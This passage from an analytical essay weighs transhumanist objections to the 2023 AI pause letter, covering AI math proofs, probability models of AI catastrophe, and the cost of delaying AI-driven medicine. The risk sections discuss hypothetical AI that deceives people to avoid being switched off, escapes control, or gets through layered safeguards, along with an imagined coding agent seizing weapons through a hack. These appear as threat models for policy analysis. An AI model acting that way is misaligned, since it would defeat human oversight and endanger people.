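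His claim about creativity also looks doubtful. On 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 to describe how waves focus. According to the conjecture, even the most intense focusing should last only briefly, so a wave is much less focused at a typical moment than at its peak. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. It is hard to see how the model could have found that equation by looking up similar requests.

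The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Researchers generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assumed it. A system that only recombined what people had written would probably have repeated that the hypothesis was true. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also reported that a model had disproved a central conjecture about a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

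Some mathematicians were less impressed by the originality. Melanie Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the literature contained very similar ideas that the AI had not credited. The zeta function paper proves a new sieve (a method of filtering numbers) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One early reader quoted by Leech and colleagues found "nothing much" original in it. Another mathematician, Frank Calegari, said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. But combining known methods to get a result that had defeated the experts already goes beyond the "relatively modest variations" Goertzel expected.

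The closest thing so far to his society of LLMs is probably OpenAI's work in September on the equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The company used roughly 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars to solve the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been doing closely related research, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had taken its direction from that work. If it had, the agents' proof would still be new, but people would deserve credit for the direction.

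### Creativity that these proofs do not test

People posed all these problems, in several cases decades before the model solved them. An open problem is a fair substitute for part of Marcus's challenge, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. But Marcus wanted a model to discover a principle for itself, and Sogge had already worked out what the local smoothing proof should establish. Anthropic (2026) expected in February that AI evaluation would have to move from solving problems to generating the questions. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) cites, imagined collaborations where people would keep the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work.

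The jazz example and the wider claim that an LLM cannot become AGI are therefore still untested. Proving theorems is one ability among many, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. The jazz example would also be hard to score, because critics would have to agree on what counts as a new genre, and Goertzel admitted that most people never invent one.

Goertzel also allowed for an exception. He doubted that a model could pass Marcus's test unless somebody upgraded the architecture so radically that it was "not just an LLM anymore". One speaker at the World Science Festival argued that this had more or less happened, and that most recent progress had come from the "harness" of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters around the models, which the speaker regarded as symbolic AI. If that is right, Goertzel could take some credit, because he had recommended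 combining LLMs with logical theorem-provers. The local smoothing proof fits this defence poorly, though. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean only the next day, so the theorem-prover seems to have checked the argument rather than found it. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 6 October results, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the surrounding software contributed.

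Even if OpenAI has since added something that makes its systems more than LLMs, that does not help Goertzel's case against the pause. The proposed pause applied to systems based on how powerful they were, whatever their architecture. It would have covered those systems too, and his assurances about pure LLMs would not apply to them.

More made a similar claim much later, in the January 2026 debate. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary from Stellar Moments, he said that LLMs were reaching the limits of scaling, were running out of good training data, and had not done anything truly novel. Mindplex's account of the debate does not include the remark, so his exact wording is uncertain. If he put it that strongly, OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture contradicted him within about four months. His narrower suggestion, that LLMs may not be the architecture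 that leads to superintelligence, could still be correct.

Goertzel no longer treats a lack of creativity as a guarantee of safety. In a later interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that "subhuman AI could kill everybody", and gave the example of the coding agent Claude Code being connected to American military systems and getting control of weapons through a hack. This does not make him a supporter of the letter, because the danger in his example comes from what people connect a model to, and a pause in training would not stop them from connecting an existing one to a weapon.

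### The letter under More's own clauses

Goertzel quoted More's clause on proportionality but did not really apply it. He asked whether the letter revealed an emergency that justified a standstill. Under a rule of proportionality, however, a larger measure needs a stronger case, and delaying a few training runs for six months requires much less evidence than stopping all AI research. The proposed pause was narrow, as it would have affected only one activity of a handful of companies.

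The letter does worse on More's review clause. Six months is a reasonable interval in a field that moves this fast, but it was only the minimum, and the signatories set no date for the pause to expire. Goertzel did not raise this objection, perhaps because the 2004 text he used has no such clause.

A proactionary thinker could accept the voluntary pause on several grounds. Companies that agree to wait do so freely. The signatories wanted independent experts to audit the safety rules, which is close to More's call for disinterested experts and review panels. The pause also had a precedent that should appeal to people who like biotechnology. In their FAQ, the Future of Life Institute's staff cited the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) because of possible hazards. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists and government experts prohibited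 certain experiments and wrote safety rules for the research. The staff credited the conference with leading to huge progress.

Goertzel's own views also suggest that a pause would do little harm. If training LLMs is not the path to AGI, a delay postpones few of AGI's benefits. He even thought progress towards AGI might speed up if companies moved their engineers to other approaches, although he did not expect them to. He also wrote that six months would make practically no difference, which implies that the pause would do little good as well as little harm.

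A proactionary case against the pause would start with its benefit. More (2006) argued, about nanotechnology, that anyone restricting a technology should make sure the benefit is worth it, because regulation brings its own risks. He doubted that regulation would help much against terrorists, who would never submit their devices to a regulator, and he feared that global rules would impose the most restrictive policy on everyone. The signatories did not estimate the benefit of a pause. They hoped that society would use the time to adapt, but Goertzel thought society adapts to a technology only as it develops, and saw no reason why a pause would push companies towards supporting displaced workers in poor countries. More's principle also requires decision makers to consider all reasonable alternatives. The signatories proposed audits, liability and new regulators alongside the pause, but did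 not consider whether those measures would be enough on their own.

The case for accepting the voluntary pause seems to me the slightly weaker of the two as the letter stands, mainly because the letter gives no end date or estimates.

Both problems are easy to fix. The signatories could have called for a pause that ended after six months unless someone made a new case for extending it, so that those who wanted the restriction would have had to justify renewing it. The government moratorium is harder to defend because it would have been compulsory and equally open-ended.

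Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide halt is broad and indefinite, and he scheduled no review. It could still be proportionate if extinction were as likely as he believes, because almost any measure is proportionate to a threat to everyone's life. Goertzel replied that he had never seen "anything resembling a rational argument" for that belief.

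## How likely a catastrophe is: multiplying conditions or adding separate dangers

Goertzel dismissed Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction in one sentence, but More tried to explain why it was improbable. The probability matters under More's principle, which allows restrictions only where a severe harm is also significantly probable. According to Wood, More's June 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", used a method from the writer Rohit Krishnan that lists everything that must be true before AI can cause a catastrophe, then multiplies the probabilities. Wood criticized the method on his blog, and More replied in a comment three days later that he had doubts about it himself.

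### Krishnan's equation

In 1961 the astrophysicist Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets. Krishnan wanted an equivalent for dangerous AI, and set it out in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Wood quotes eight of its conditions from More's essay:

- The AI has real intelligence, which Krishnan found hard to define but thought people would recognise.
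- It is agentic, with goals of its own that it acts on unprompted.
- It can act in the world, which requires an accurate picture of how the world works.
- It is uncontrollable.
- It is unique, so no rival AI competes with it.
- It has an alien morality.
- It can improve itself.
- It can deceive people, who would otherwise see its intentions and switch it off.

If the conditions are independent, so that learning that one holds does not change the probability of the others, the chance that all eight hold is the product of their separate chances. That is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent, if each has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, if each has a 90 per cent chance. (These figures, like the others in this section's calculations, are illustrations and not anyone's estimates.) Less than doubling each input increases the result about 110-fold, so someone who can't decide between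 50 and 90 per cent learns very little from the multiplication.

The result also depends on how many conditions are listed. Krishnan's equation has a ninth, that the AI develops fast, and at 50 per cent this would halve the smaller result to 0.2 per cent. Adding a condition can never raise the probability, so each one needs to be necessary, and some of these look doubtful. Deception is necessary only if people could otherwise switch the AI off, but the list already assumes that they can't control it. Self-improvement is unnecessary if engineers keep improving the AI themselves. Krishnan mentions an argument that several AIs might coordinate, which would make uniqueness unnecessary too, though he considers it speculative. Without those three, the remaining five conditions at 50 per cent give about 3 per cent, eight times the 0.4 per cent from all eight.

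Krishnan's own total was lower than most other estimates, but he wrote that listing the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to concerns about AI safety, which had at first seemed silly to him. He also noted that most of the variables change with time, and that an AI meeting several of them would probably arrive eventually. A low estimate therefore needs to specify the date it applies to. A low figure for the models of 2024 would be a good argument against a six-month pause in 2023, but a much weaker one against Yudkowsky's indefinite halt, which also covers every later model.

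### When one condition makes another likelier

Multiplying the separate chances of each condition gives the wrong answer if the conditions depend on one another. Each chance after the first should be a conditional probability, the chance of that condition given that the earlier ones are true. The chance of A and B together is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The chance of A, B and C together is that result multiplied by the chance of C given both A and B.

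Suppose there is an even chance that AI research produces something extremely powerful. If it does, each of the eight conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered alone, each condition therefore has a 50 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all eight hold is 0.5 × 0.9⁸ + 0.5 × 0.1⁸, or about 21.5 per cent. Multiplying the eight separate probabilities would give 0.4 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 55.

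Krishnan assumed the conditions were independent because each can occur without the others. An AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, for example. But conditions that can occur separately may still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though some tall people are light. Krishnan conceded, drawing on finance, that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1". He said his equation was about AI that is smart enough to worry about, not a hypothetical AI so smart that people are like dust to it. Yudkowsky fears something close to the second kind, so the equation is least reliable for the scenario More wanted to assess.

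Krishnan also expected readers to adjust each figure with the others in mind, which would amount to using conditional probabilities. Erik Jenner, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum about a survey that asked people for such figures, thought this might work for one person who had spent a lot of time on it. He warned that many survey respondents would answer close to 50 per cent because anything else feels overconfident, or would fail to take the earlier steps as given. When many figures are multiplied together, both habits tend to make the result too small.

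A low estimate can still be correct, because a catastrophe that really does require eight unlikely things is unlikely. Some dependencies between the conditions also lower the risk. For example, if an AI's morality looked alien early on, its developers would probably keep it under tighter control.

Some of the inputs have also changed since Krishnan wrote that ChatGPT was "entirely reactive". The agents that OpenAI set to work on fluid flow meet only part of his condition for agency, because people gave them their goal. Even so, 50 per cent for agency now looks low, and raising it to 100 per cent would double the product.

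### Wood's separate routes to catastrophe

Wood objects that the eight conditions describe only one way for things to go wrong. Someone might misconfigure an AI or hack it. It might have design flaws, encounter an environment its creators had not anticipated, or interact with other advanced AIs in ways nobody foresaw. Few of these obviously require an alien morality or skill at deception. Wood sorts the possibilities into four types of failure and says their probabilities should be added, so each one raises the total.

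If four independent dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of escaping all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one. Simply adding the four chances gives 20 per cent, which is too high because it counts cases where dangers strike together more than once. If the dangers have a common cause, the chance of at least one is lower, though it can't fall below 5 per cent. That chance therefore stays between 5 and 20 per cent however the dangers are related, whereas the probability that eight conditions at 50 per cent all hold together can be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. This makes Wood's additive method much less sensitive to mistakes about dependence, but a pessimist can inflate the total by splitting one danger into two and giving each the full 5 per cent.

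Wood also complicated his own case by writing that humanity's demise would come from a combination of adverse developments in two or more factors. If a catastrophe requires at least two of the four 5 per cent dangers, the chance is only about 1.4 per cent. Each danger also has its own conditions. Hackers, for instance, would have to get into a powerful system and then do damage that nobody could contain.

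A sensible estimate multiplies the probabilities of the conditions along each route to catastrophe, then combines the results across routes. Even if More and Wood agreed on this method, they could still disagree about how many routes there are and how hard each one is to complete.

### What More conceded

In his comment of 26 June 2023, More wrote that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach". He said he had explained it in his essay but then listed obstacles to an AI disaster without multiplying anything. Wood had described him as arriving at a very small number, and More accepted some of the blame for the misunderstanding and promised to clarify the point on his blog. He still thought his approach mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but agreed that adding made a lot of sense for the full range of AI risks.

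This concession could change the verdict under his own principle. If the threshold for a significant probability is 10 per cent, each of the four dangers would fall below it, but their combined probability of 18.5 per cent would exceed it. More said that the proactionary approach applies to all AI risks, so someone deciding whether to restrict large training runs should presumably look at the total. A total above the threshold would not by itself justify the pause, because a pause might remove only a small part of the risk. For example, it would not stop people from hacking or misconfiguring models already in use.

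Treating AI doom separately is fair to Yudkowsky, who predicts one specific outcome. But that outcome could have several chances to happen, because several laboratories are building powerful systems and each will build more. If twenty systems each had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the combined chance would be about 7.7 per cent.

Others doubt that any such calculation should guide governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* acknowledges that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. It adds that governments have to prioritise, and gives alien invasion as an example of a risk they don't worry much about. If the estimates are that unreliable, supporters of a restriction will struggle to show a significant probability by either method, and the outcome again depends on who has the burden of proof.

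### Brakes on the singularity

More has since written about speed, the condition missing from the list Wood quoted. Speed matters because people would have time to test and correct an AI that improved slowly. Those who expect a technological singularity think that once AI can improve itself, its progress will be so fast that the old rules of economic and social life stop applying. In 2025 More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He expects economic, organisational, regulatory and psychological obstacles to slow the change.

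More had made much the same case in 1998, in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to the novelist Vernor Vinge. He was sure that AI would reach the human level but doubted that it would then leap far beyond it. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves smarter. He argued that thinking faster would not make a major difference without better ideas about what intelligence is. Even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which the growth of intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

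Yudkowsky called doubt about a leap from human-level to superhuman AI the best objection anyone had raised. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he answered that an AI with all the human abilities would also have a computer's speed, and could understand and redesign its own architecture, which the brain can't do. He granted that progress might stall at about the human level, since people's roughly equal intelligence could reflect a universal bottleneck. But he thought any stall would last ten years at most.

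Thorstad (2022) takes a similar view to More's, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. One reader of More's August essay noted that American productivity rose by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. In reply, someone who appears to be More agreed that there was no sign yet of faster growth, but added that many enthusiasts expect a sudden break in the trend. Past growth figures can't rule out such a break.

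The obstacles More describes mainly slow the spread of AI. In a conversation that Giulio Prisco, another veteran of the Extropians list, summarised in *A conversation with Max More*, he said that regulation and culture often make people adopt technology along a slow S-curve. A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI faces fewer of these obstacles, because it can use a new model without waiting for customers to accept it. More also wrote in 1998 that a very fast human-level AI would still have trouble with long chains of reasoning, but OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 are evidence against that. His argument is a reason to think an overnight takeover less likely, but it has little bearing on hacking or misconfiguration.

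### Would differently trained AIs all turn against people?

According to Stellar Moments, More asked in the January 2026 debate why AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all come to act against humans in the same way, and why some wouldn't settle for good enough results or accept trade-offs. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning against people, the chance of all ten doing so would be one in ten billion.

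Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that each AI's chance of turning on people is independent of the others'. In his view, the danger comes from building AI whose workings its developers can't inspect, and any such method leads to remarkably similar problems. Because all ten AIs would share this cause, the chance that they all turn could be as high as the chance that one does. He adds that they need not share any goals. Bill Gates, he says, wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars. Similarly, an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would look to its victims just like an AI with one.

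This answers the question about convergence well, because AIs can be indifferent to people without coordinating. It doesn't explain why training should so rarely produce an AI that cares about people. Krishnan expected the opposite, because people supply the data and help define the goals. The comparison with Gates doesn't help much either, because he harms no one by withholding the billion dollars. The Human+ AI Project, which organised the debate, complains that Yudkowsky's metaphors leave out feedback and oversight and present a possible outcome as inevitable.

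More's point about variety can also support the pessimists. If a single hostile AI is enough for a catastrophe, ten AIs that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being hostile give a 65 per cent chance of at least one hostile AI. The outcome then depends on whether people and the other AIs can stop it. Sandberg put his hope in layers of imperfect safeguards, which he compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If failures are independent, four layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But an AI clever enough to get through one layer may well get through the rest. Sandberg conceded that the layers would fail eventually, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

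Yudkowsky replied that the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim that building it will kill everyone, not that it might. To defend that title, he has to show that practically every route ends in extinction. More's clause on restrictions requires far less, only a significant probability.

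## Opportunity cost: medicine, longer lives and growth lost to a pause

Under More's principle, a significant probability of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify a pause, because the opportunity cost, the benefits people would give up by pausing, also counts. The letter's transhumanist critics named several losses, above all lives that better medicine might save, but they didn't work out how much of the loss a six-month pause would cause.

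### The critics' claims

Only Goertzel gave a number. He wrote that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to ageing, and that even a slightly superhuman AGI could surely put "a very major dent" in the problem. He also hoped that AGI would cure cancer and mental illness, solve climate change, and provide fusion energy and cheap food. He quoted the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said there may be a 10 per cent probability that people will die if they build AGI, but a 100 per cent probability if they don't.

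More seems to have objected to the six-month moratorium by early April 2023, well before his June essay. According to *AI Apocalypse*, by the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2023), More called it "a terrible idea" and warned of significant socioeconomic costs, including slower progress in biomedical research and life extension. In the June essay, which Wood quotes, More made the general point that precautionary regulation "reduces the benefits that could have been realized".

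In a May 2023 statement, Kurzweil mentioned tremendous benefits of AI in medicine and health, education, and renewable energy to replace fossil fuels, but he gave no figures. He thought people could address the signatories' safety concerns in a more tailored way, without compromising research in those fields.

Kurzweil and More were talking mostly about ordinary research that improves as AI improves. Goertzel's figure and Bach's remark depend on AGI, so a pause on LLMs loses those lives only if it also delays AGI.

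### Lives lost per day of delay

At 130,000 deaths a day, about 23.7 million people die of diseases of ageing in six months (130,000 × 182.5 days). A pause costs that many lives only if it delays a cure by the full six months and the cure would have prevented every one of those deaths. A more general formula is:

lives lost = D × T × p × a

The number of lives lost to a pause is the number of deaths a day multiplied by the length of the pause in days, the share of the pause that carries over to the date of the cure, and the share of deaths that the cure prevents. If a six-month pause delays the cure by only 18 days, about 10 per cent of the pause carries over. If the cure prevents half of the 130,000 deaths a day, the loss is 130,000 × 182.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 1.2 million lives.

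| Share of the pause carried over (p) | Share of deaths prevented (a) | Lives lost to a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23.7 million |
| 50% | 50% | 5.9 million |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 50% | 119,000 |
| 0% | any | 0 |

The shares are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. But 119,000 deaths is still a large number, and the critics were right that anyone proposing a pause should have tried to estimate the harm a delay could cause.

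For a cure that depends on AGI, p is the product of two fractions. If half of the pause carries over to the date of AGI, and a fifth of any delay to AGI carries over to the cure, then p is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. The value of a also has to allow for the possibility that AI never produces a cure. If there is an even chance of a cure, and it would prevent half the deaths, then a, the expected share of deaths prevented, is 25 per cent. Since everyone eventually dies, preventing a death means postponing it, perhaps by decades or by only a few months.

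The daily figure is uncertain too. Wood (2026) uses about 100,000, which would reduce the maximum from 23.7 million to about 18.3 million. Strictly speaking, D should be daily deaths around the time the cure arrives, because the people who die then are the ones who miss it. That number will probably be higher than today's because the world's population is aging.

Bach's figure of 100 per cent applies only if nobody ever builds AGI or finds another cure. A six-month delay changes an individual's prospects much less. The maximum of 23.7 million deaths is about 0.3 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so even if the pause delayed a perfect cure by the full six months, an average person's chance of living to see it would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. The drop would be much larger for old people and much smaller for young people.

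By the same formula, Yudkowsky's indefinite halt would lead to far more preventable deaths. If it lasted the thirty years that he thought safety research could easily take, about 1.4 billion people would die of diseases of ageing, at Goertzel's rate. A larger share of the delay would also carry over to any cure that depends on AGI, because nobody could build AGI during the halt. If such a cure were delayed by the full thirty years and would have prevented half the deaths, about 700 million people would die who could have been saved, roughly 600 times the 1.2 million in the example above. The argument from lost cures is therefore a serious objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, though only a modest one to the letter. Someone can still consistently think that avoiding extinction justifies accepting these deaths.

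### Do the critics' own views support a large cost?

Goertzel gave the daily figure as an example of the good AGI could do, and never calculated the 23.7 million total himself. He could not consistently have attributed the loss of all those lives to the pause, because he believed that LLMs are not the path to AGI.

He was less careful about how the pause would affect AGI. He suggested that it might speed up progress if companies redeployed their engineers, but wrote in the same article that it would slow progress towards AGI-oriented work with a far greater upside. Both could be true if an LLM is a useful component of an AGI and GPT-5 would have been a better component than GPT-4, a possibility he allowed for. In that case p is above zero but probably small. If the engineers had really moved to better approaches, p could even have been negative, meaning that the pause would have brought the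 cure forward.

If Goertzel is wrong and LLMs do lead to AGI, p could be large, but the pause would also have delayed the systems that the signatories feared. A critic who argues that stronger LLMs are a step towards a cure for ageing can't also treat them as harmless tools when counting the risks.

More has become less optimistic about the timing. In his conversation with Prisco, he doubted that LLMs, or the transformer design behind them, would solve complex biological problems like ageing in the immediate future. He thought biological breakthroughs might come too late for his own generation, and recommended that people interested in the future treat biostasis, his preferred term for cryonics, as "Plan A". Yet in the January 2026 debate, as Mindplex describes it, he stressed the risks of not using AGI, because ageing is killing everyone now alive and AGI could help. These views are consistent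 if he expects AGI to come from a different architecture, but in that case a pause on LLMs in 2023 would hardly have delayed a cure for ageing.

He also evidently thinks safety can justify some delay, since he told Wood that the safety measures in his June essay would slow AI development compared with doing nothing. He therefore disagrees with the signatories about how much safety a given delay provides.

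### How fast AI reaches patients

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of how quickly AI can produce new medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to identify the drug's target and to design the molecule. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that in an earlier trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could forcibly breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after 12 weeks.

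In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before an application for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

AI sped up only the early part of this process. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, said that going from nothing to a candidate drug takes 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." The Phase 3 trial has a traditional design. It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 40 for 52 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is taking which. Even if a stronger model could find a candidate overnight, it would save at most 18 months from a process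 that takes most of a decade.

Long trials postpone the harm a pause does to patients but don't reduce it. Discovery comes before the trials, so a drug that researchers discover six months late will also reach patients six months late, however long the trials take. For a drug that nobody could find without a stronger model, the delay may be nearly as long as the pause.

The share is smaller when a stronger model only speeds up work that existing models can already do. Suppose chemists need 12 months to find a drug with existing AI and 9 months with a better model. If a pause delays the better model by six months, the chemists do half the work with the old model and the other half in 4.5 months with the new one. They take 10.5 months instead of 9, so the six-month pause delays the drug by 1.5 months, and p is 25 per cent. The share can be lower still if finished candidates have to wait for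 money or trial sites, because a drug found later may spend less time waiting.

Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) provides evidence of such bottlenecks. It cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that more than $18 billion had gone into over 200 biotechnology companies that advertise their use of AI, and that 75 of their drugs or vaccines had entered trials. Investors were starting to lose confidence. The experts Fortune consulted blamed the economy and regulation more than any failure of the technology.

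As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other AI candidates have failed in early trials. Both zasocitinib and rentosertib were already in human trials when the letter came out, so the proposed pause could not have delayed their discovery.

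Rentosertib is not sure to succeed either. According to the tracker, which uses FDA figures, 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 3. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster clinical trials, gives an average Phase 3 success rate of about 58 per cent.

### Why ageing is an especially slow case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, and wait for the drug to show an effect.

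Teslo's best evidence that better drug candidates are not enough to attract investment is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test candidate drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict the effect in women so well that almost 84 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so to prove that a drug prevents them, companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

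Treatments for ageing are even harder to test, because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a treatment lengthens life. AI could help by finding biomarkers (measurable signs in the body) that predict this effect sooner, but regulators would have to accept them. According to Teslo, getting bone density accepted as such a measure for osteoporosis took 12 years, largely because different companies held the trial data and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work.

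*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently clever AI could simulate the human body and make most trials unnecessary, as a believer in superintelligence might argue. LLMs improved quickly because people could rate their answers, whereas feedback on a treatment for ageing would take years or decades and would have to cover thousands of possible side effects. Teslo also points out that AI trained mostly on cell cultures and animals can't learn enough about people without data from human trials. These problems make an immediate cure less likely than Goertzel's "little doubt" implies, though a superintelligence might still find a way round them.

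Much of this evidence supports More's original complaint about precaution, but as a criticism of medical regulation rather than of the pause letter. Teslo thinks slow regulation is one of the main obstacles, and prefers Australia's system, in which an ethics committee can approve most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. If reforms like this brought a treatment for ageing forward by one year, they would save about 20 times as many days as a six-month pause would lose at a p of 10 per cent. A transhumanist whose main concern is the 130,000 deaths a day would therefore probably do more good by opposing slow regulation than by opposing the pause letter.

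### Growth

The critics said little about economic growth. Goertzel predicted "an era of abundance" in which nobody has to work for a living, and More mentioned socioeconomic costs, but neither estimated a growth rate nor a sum of money. In Turing Church's *A conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recorded on 1 April 2023, Prisco objected on other grounds. He expected armies, companies and criminals to continue their research in secret, and he thought people had a duty to help AIs, their "mind children", develop.

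The economist Robin Hanson, who was not one of the six, made a fuller argument in early March, a few weeks before the letter. In *AI Risk Again*, published on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. He expects that, if past trends continue, it will go through a transition in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and then double every few months or faster.

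Hanson objected to the assumption that slowing AI would only spread the same progress over a longer time. He thought progress was more fragile, and that regulation inspired by vague fears had mostly stopped several promising technologies rather than slowing them. His main example was nuclear power, which he believed regulation had kept from achieving most of its potential for seventy years. In his comment to Wood, More also cited American nuclear regulation as a classic example of harmful regulation.

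If Hanson is right, p can be greater than 100 per cent. If a six-month pause led to regulation that held AI back for ten years, p would be 2,000 per cent. This worry wasn't absurd, because the signatories did want new regulators and their pause had no end date. But nuclear regulation is permanent and compulsory, so it is weaker evidence about a voluntary agreement among a handful of companies.

Hanson argued against the moratorium in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He said that AIs were still quite weak and had a long way to go before they would have a big economic impact, though he expected them to make people much richer eventually. A pause would therefore have caused little immediate loss of output, and most of the loss would have come from delaying later benefits.

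The size of that cost depends heavily on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Suppose AI eventually adds half a percentage point a year to growth, and a pause delays the start by six months. World output would be about 0.25 per cent lower than without the pause, or about $250 billion a year in an economy of $100 trillion. If the pause delays the start by only 10 per cent of its length, the loss is about $25 billion a year. In Hanson's fast scenario, the economy doubles every three months, so a full six-month delay would leave it only a quarter as large on any given date as it would have been without the pause, although it would still reach the same size six months later.

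### Benefits that the pause would have left alone

The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have left existing systems in use, which answers much of the objection. Goertzel's example of what LLMs could do for medicine was a news story about ChatGPT correctly diagnosing a dog after a vet had failed to. The owner used a model that was already available, so a pause in training stronger ones would not have prevented the diagnosis.

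Much medical AI is also specialised, and models that design drugs generally take far less computation to train than GPT-4 did. A threshold based on training computation, as the institute's staff suggested, would probably have exempted them. According to Cannon, More himself favoured special-purpose AI over general AI. If specialised systems can meet most of medicine's needs, patients would lose relatively little from a pause on the largest general ones.

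Goertzel answered that a pause would freeze LLMs while they were still "banal and hallucinatory", and that beneficial applications in almost every industry would develop more slowly. He had a point, because if the laboratories had stopped for six months in 2023, many of the better models that followed would probably have come out somewhat later, and doctors and researchers who use them would have had to wait. The models that proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026 can do things that GPT-4 couldn't, and at least some of those abilities are probably useful in medicine. The reply about existing systems therefore shows only that the loss would have been smaller.

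### Wood's plan to treat ageing without superintelligence

Bach's remark leaves out the possibility of treating ageing without building AGI. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that creative extensions of existing AI and biotechnology can do this, and he thinks it would make AI development safer. He hypothesises that people who see no other hope of escaping death from ageing become willing to gamble on superintelligence, and that visible progress in the laboratory would make them more patient. He has often heard arguments like Bach's, but he offers no survey or other systematic evidence that the motive is widespread. He grants that profit, geopolitics and prestige also push developers to hurry.

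Wood thinks missing data is holding the field back. Researchers have a growing number of treatments that repair particular kinds of damage in ageing cells and tissues, but they know little about the effects of combining them. He compares the situation with AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. Its developers could train it only because other researchers had spent five decades working out protein structures by hand.

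The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where Wood is part-time executive director, is trying to produce the missing data with mice. Its researchers start with ordinary mice aged 18 months, which on average have about 12 months left to live, and aim to at least double that remaining time. In human terms, people treated at 50 would live to an average age of 110 instead of 80. The first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their benefits added up but fell far short of the goal. A second project, now in a pilot phase, will combine eight treatments and give most of them to each mouse more than once.

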